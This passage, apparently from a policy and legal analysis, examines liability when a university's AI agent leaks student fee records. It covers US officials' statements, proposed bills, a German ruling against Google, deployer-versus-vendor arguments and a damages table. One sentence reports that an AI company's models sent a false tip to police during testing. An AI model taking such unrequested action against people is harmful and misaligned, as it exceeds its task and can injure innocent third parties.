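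Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies now in effect face a federal requirement to keep unalterable logs of who authorised each task and within what limits, but remarks at a conference don't support so strong a conclusion. Keeping such logs is still sensible, especially for vendors, since the FTC has reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluation group METR. Most private universities face less risk from the FTC because its general consumer-protection powers do not usually extend to nonprofits.

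The White House wants to rely more on lawsuits than on new rules to keep AI companies careful. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on 15 September that the best way to guarantee safety is that "creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Wright 2026, *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*). He also said the government would not shield AI companies from liability (Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). "Creators" most naturally means the vendor and the model company. Bessent did not explain what a customer that configures an agent should pay.

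The threat of lawsuits deters a company only if someone could win one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports a warning from the law professor Gabriel Weil that if an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it, the law as it stands might hold nobody liable. Two proposals in Congress would fill part of the gap:

- A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable for not reasonably limiting how well their models can hack.
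- A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would make developers answer for harm however careful they had been.

The Hawley–Murphy bill would probably make no difference to a misdirected fee record. Trahan's approach is much broader, because it would not require an injured person to prove that anyone was careless. On 9 October the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and fix any harm, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a false tip to police during testing.

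A German court has gone further than US officials. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. Google argued that users could check the answers themselves and generally knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both arguments and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". This reasoning is close to that in *Moffatt*, where Air Canada was held responsible for everything on its website.

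If other courts agree, a general warning that "AI can make mistakes" would do little to protect the university. A specific notice about the $500 limit on waivers should still help. The ruling is less useful for dividing a loss between companies, since Google both built the system and offered it to the public.

### Whether the deployer or the vendor should pay

Schneier argues for making deployers liable. A company that hired people to write its summaries would be liable for their mistakes, so letting it blame software would reward it for replacing them. This is a strong argument about the injured person's claim. The university chose to use an agent and saves money by doing so, and a student may not know that the vendor exists. She should not have to find out whose cache failed before she can be compensated.

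Gabison and Xian set out the economic case for vendor liability, which is that the party able to avoid an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. Users may be unable to spot a defect in an agent or fix one they find. If 50 universities use the same service, the vendor can test a new cache once, but if the universities were responsible, each would have to run its own tests without seeing the code.

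Vendors object that they cannot price the risk of an agent because they cannot predict what customers will do with it. This objection has some merit when the harm comes from credentials or instructions the customer chose, but almost none when it comes from an update the vendor wrote and released.

Gabison and Xian also describe a compromise based on the Coase theorem, an economic result about bargaining. Once the law makes clear who is liable, the parties can move the risk by contract to whoever can handle it best. However, the theorem assumes that bargaining is easy. As Common Paper's figures showed, almost all cloud contracts keep a liability cap of one year's fees, and a small college may have no chance to bargain.

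Herbosch doubts that AI needs a new liability system, arguing that AI agents largely resemble traditional products and that their difficult features have precedents. For example, it can be unclear whether an AI system caused a particular harm, but courts already face similar uncertainty when a patient fails to recover after poor treatment. Herbosch would make targeted changes for highly complex systems and for systems that largely benefit people other than those who pay for them.

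Herbosch also distinguishes victims by how much control they had, contrasting a driver who chooses an autonomous vehicle with a hospital patient who does not know AI is involved. The student is closer to the patient because, although she may know she is talking to software, she did not choose it and cannot inspect it.

The hardest cases for all these positions are those in which everyone was careful. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate theory if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk. Even a well-designed and well-supervised agent will make some mistakes, and a student harmed by one could lose a negligence claim. She would then bear the loss unless the law made someone pay regardless of fault.

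Liability does not have to fall on a single party in every case. As Yao points out, tort law has long had ways to let a victim recover from several wrongdoers and then divide the damages among them. For developers, Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard, which would require the agent to check its limits before acting, disclose uncertainty, confirm important steps and keep detailed logs. The vendor's October version would have failed the first requirement because it never checked that a record belonged to the person receiving it.

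The most sensible arrangement is probably for the university to compensate the student and then recover from the vendor the cost of any harm the vendor could have prevented. At present, the university's contract with the vendor often blocks that recovery.

### Who bears the $600,000

With the faulty cache, the vendor is clearly at fault. It released an untested feature and broke its promise to give 30 days' notice.

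In a variation on these facts, the vendor is not at fault. The university kept its old credential, which opened every record, and relied on a standing instruction to limit what the agent read. The contract allowed updates without notice, and the vendor tested its new model with reasonable care. The new model followed the instruction less often and sent out the same 1,200 records.

In both versions, the students claim from the university, which initially pays the full $600,000. The table shows what the university can then recover. Unless stated otherwise, the indemnity covers students' claims that result from the vendor's security failures or unapproved changes.

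| Contract | Vendor at fault: vendor pays / university bears | Vendor not at fault: vendor pays / university bears |
|---|---|---|
| No indemnity | $120,000 / $480,000 | $0 / $600,000 |
| Indemnity inside the cap | $120,000 / $480,000 | $0 / $600,000 |
| Indemnity outside the cap | $540,000 / $60,000 | $0 / $600,000 |
| Indemnity outside the cap that also covers the university's own costs | $600,000 / $0 | $0 / $600,000 |
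| Indemnity outside the cap for students' claims, whatever the cause | $540,000 / $60,000 | $420,000 / $180,000 |

If the liability cap applies to the indemnity, the university recovers no more money than it would without one, though the indemnity may make the claim easier to prove. If the cap doesn't apply, the indemnity covers the $420,000 in settlements, and the university can use the ordinary $120,000 limit for part of its own $180,000 in costs. Alternatively, a cap of five times the annual fees would cover the whole loss if the vendor was at fault, but few cloud contracts include a higher cap for data breaches.

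Few vendors would agree to the clause in the last row, since they would be paying for the university's own carelessness with a credential. Without that clause, an indemnity pays the university nothing when the vendor has done nothing wrong.

The vendor would also point to the university's failure to read its sample of emails. A court might refuse to compensate the university for losses it could have avoided, which would leave only the losses from the first two days. At $500 a student, those come to about $133,000. That is still above the $120,000 cap, so without an indemnity the vendor would pay $120,000 either way. With an indemnity outside the cap, the argument could cut the vendor's bill from $540,000 to about $133,000. The contract should therefore state whether the indemnity shrinks if the university was partly at fault.

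#### When students sue the vendor

The cap does not bind the students, so the result can depend on whom they sue. Suppose there is no indemnity, and a court holds the vendor 70% and the university 30% responsible for the $420,000. In some US states, the students can collect the full amount from either defendant, which can then claim the other's share from it.

If the students sue only the university, it should be able to recover $294,000 from the vendor. But if the cap covers this kind of claim, the university recovers at most $120,000 and bears $480,000 in total, counting its own $180,000 costs. If the students sue only the vendor, the vendor pays them $420,000 and claims $126,000 back from the university. The university can recover $120,000 of its own costs under the contract, so it bears $186,000 in total.

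The university also pays $186,000 in a state where each defendant pays only its own share. The two results differ by the vendor's $294,000 share, which the cap otherwise shifts to the university.

#### Whether the vendor can pay

The vendor may be unable to pass the loss on to anyone, because the fault was in its own cache and the standard indemnities from Anthropic and OpenAI cover only intellectual-property claims.

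An update also reaches many customers at once. If 50 universities had the same leak and the same indemnity outside the cap, the vendor would owe $27 million, while collecting $6 million a year in fees from them. A small vendor could go bankrupt and leave the universities to pay most of the bill. The university should ask for proof that the vendor has enough insurance to cover a failure that affects all its customers, and check whether its own policy covers a leak that starts in a vendor's software.
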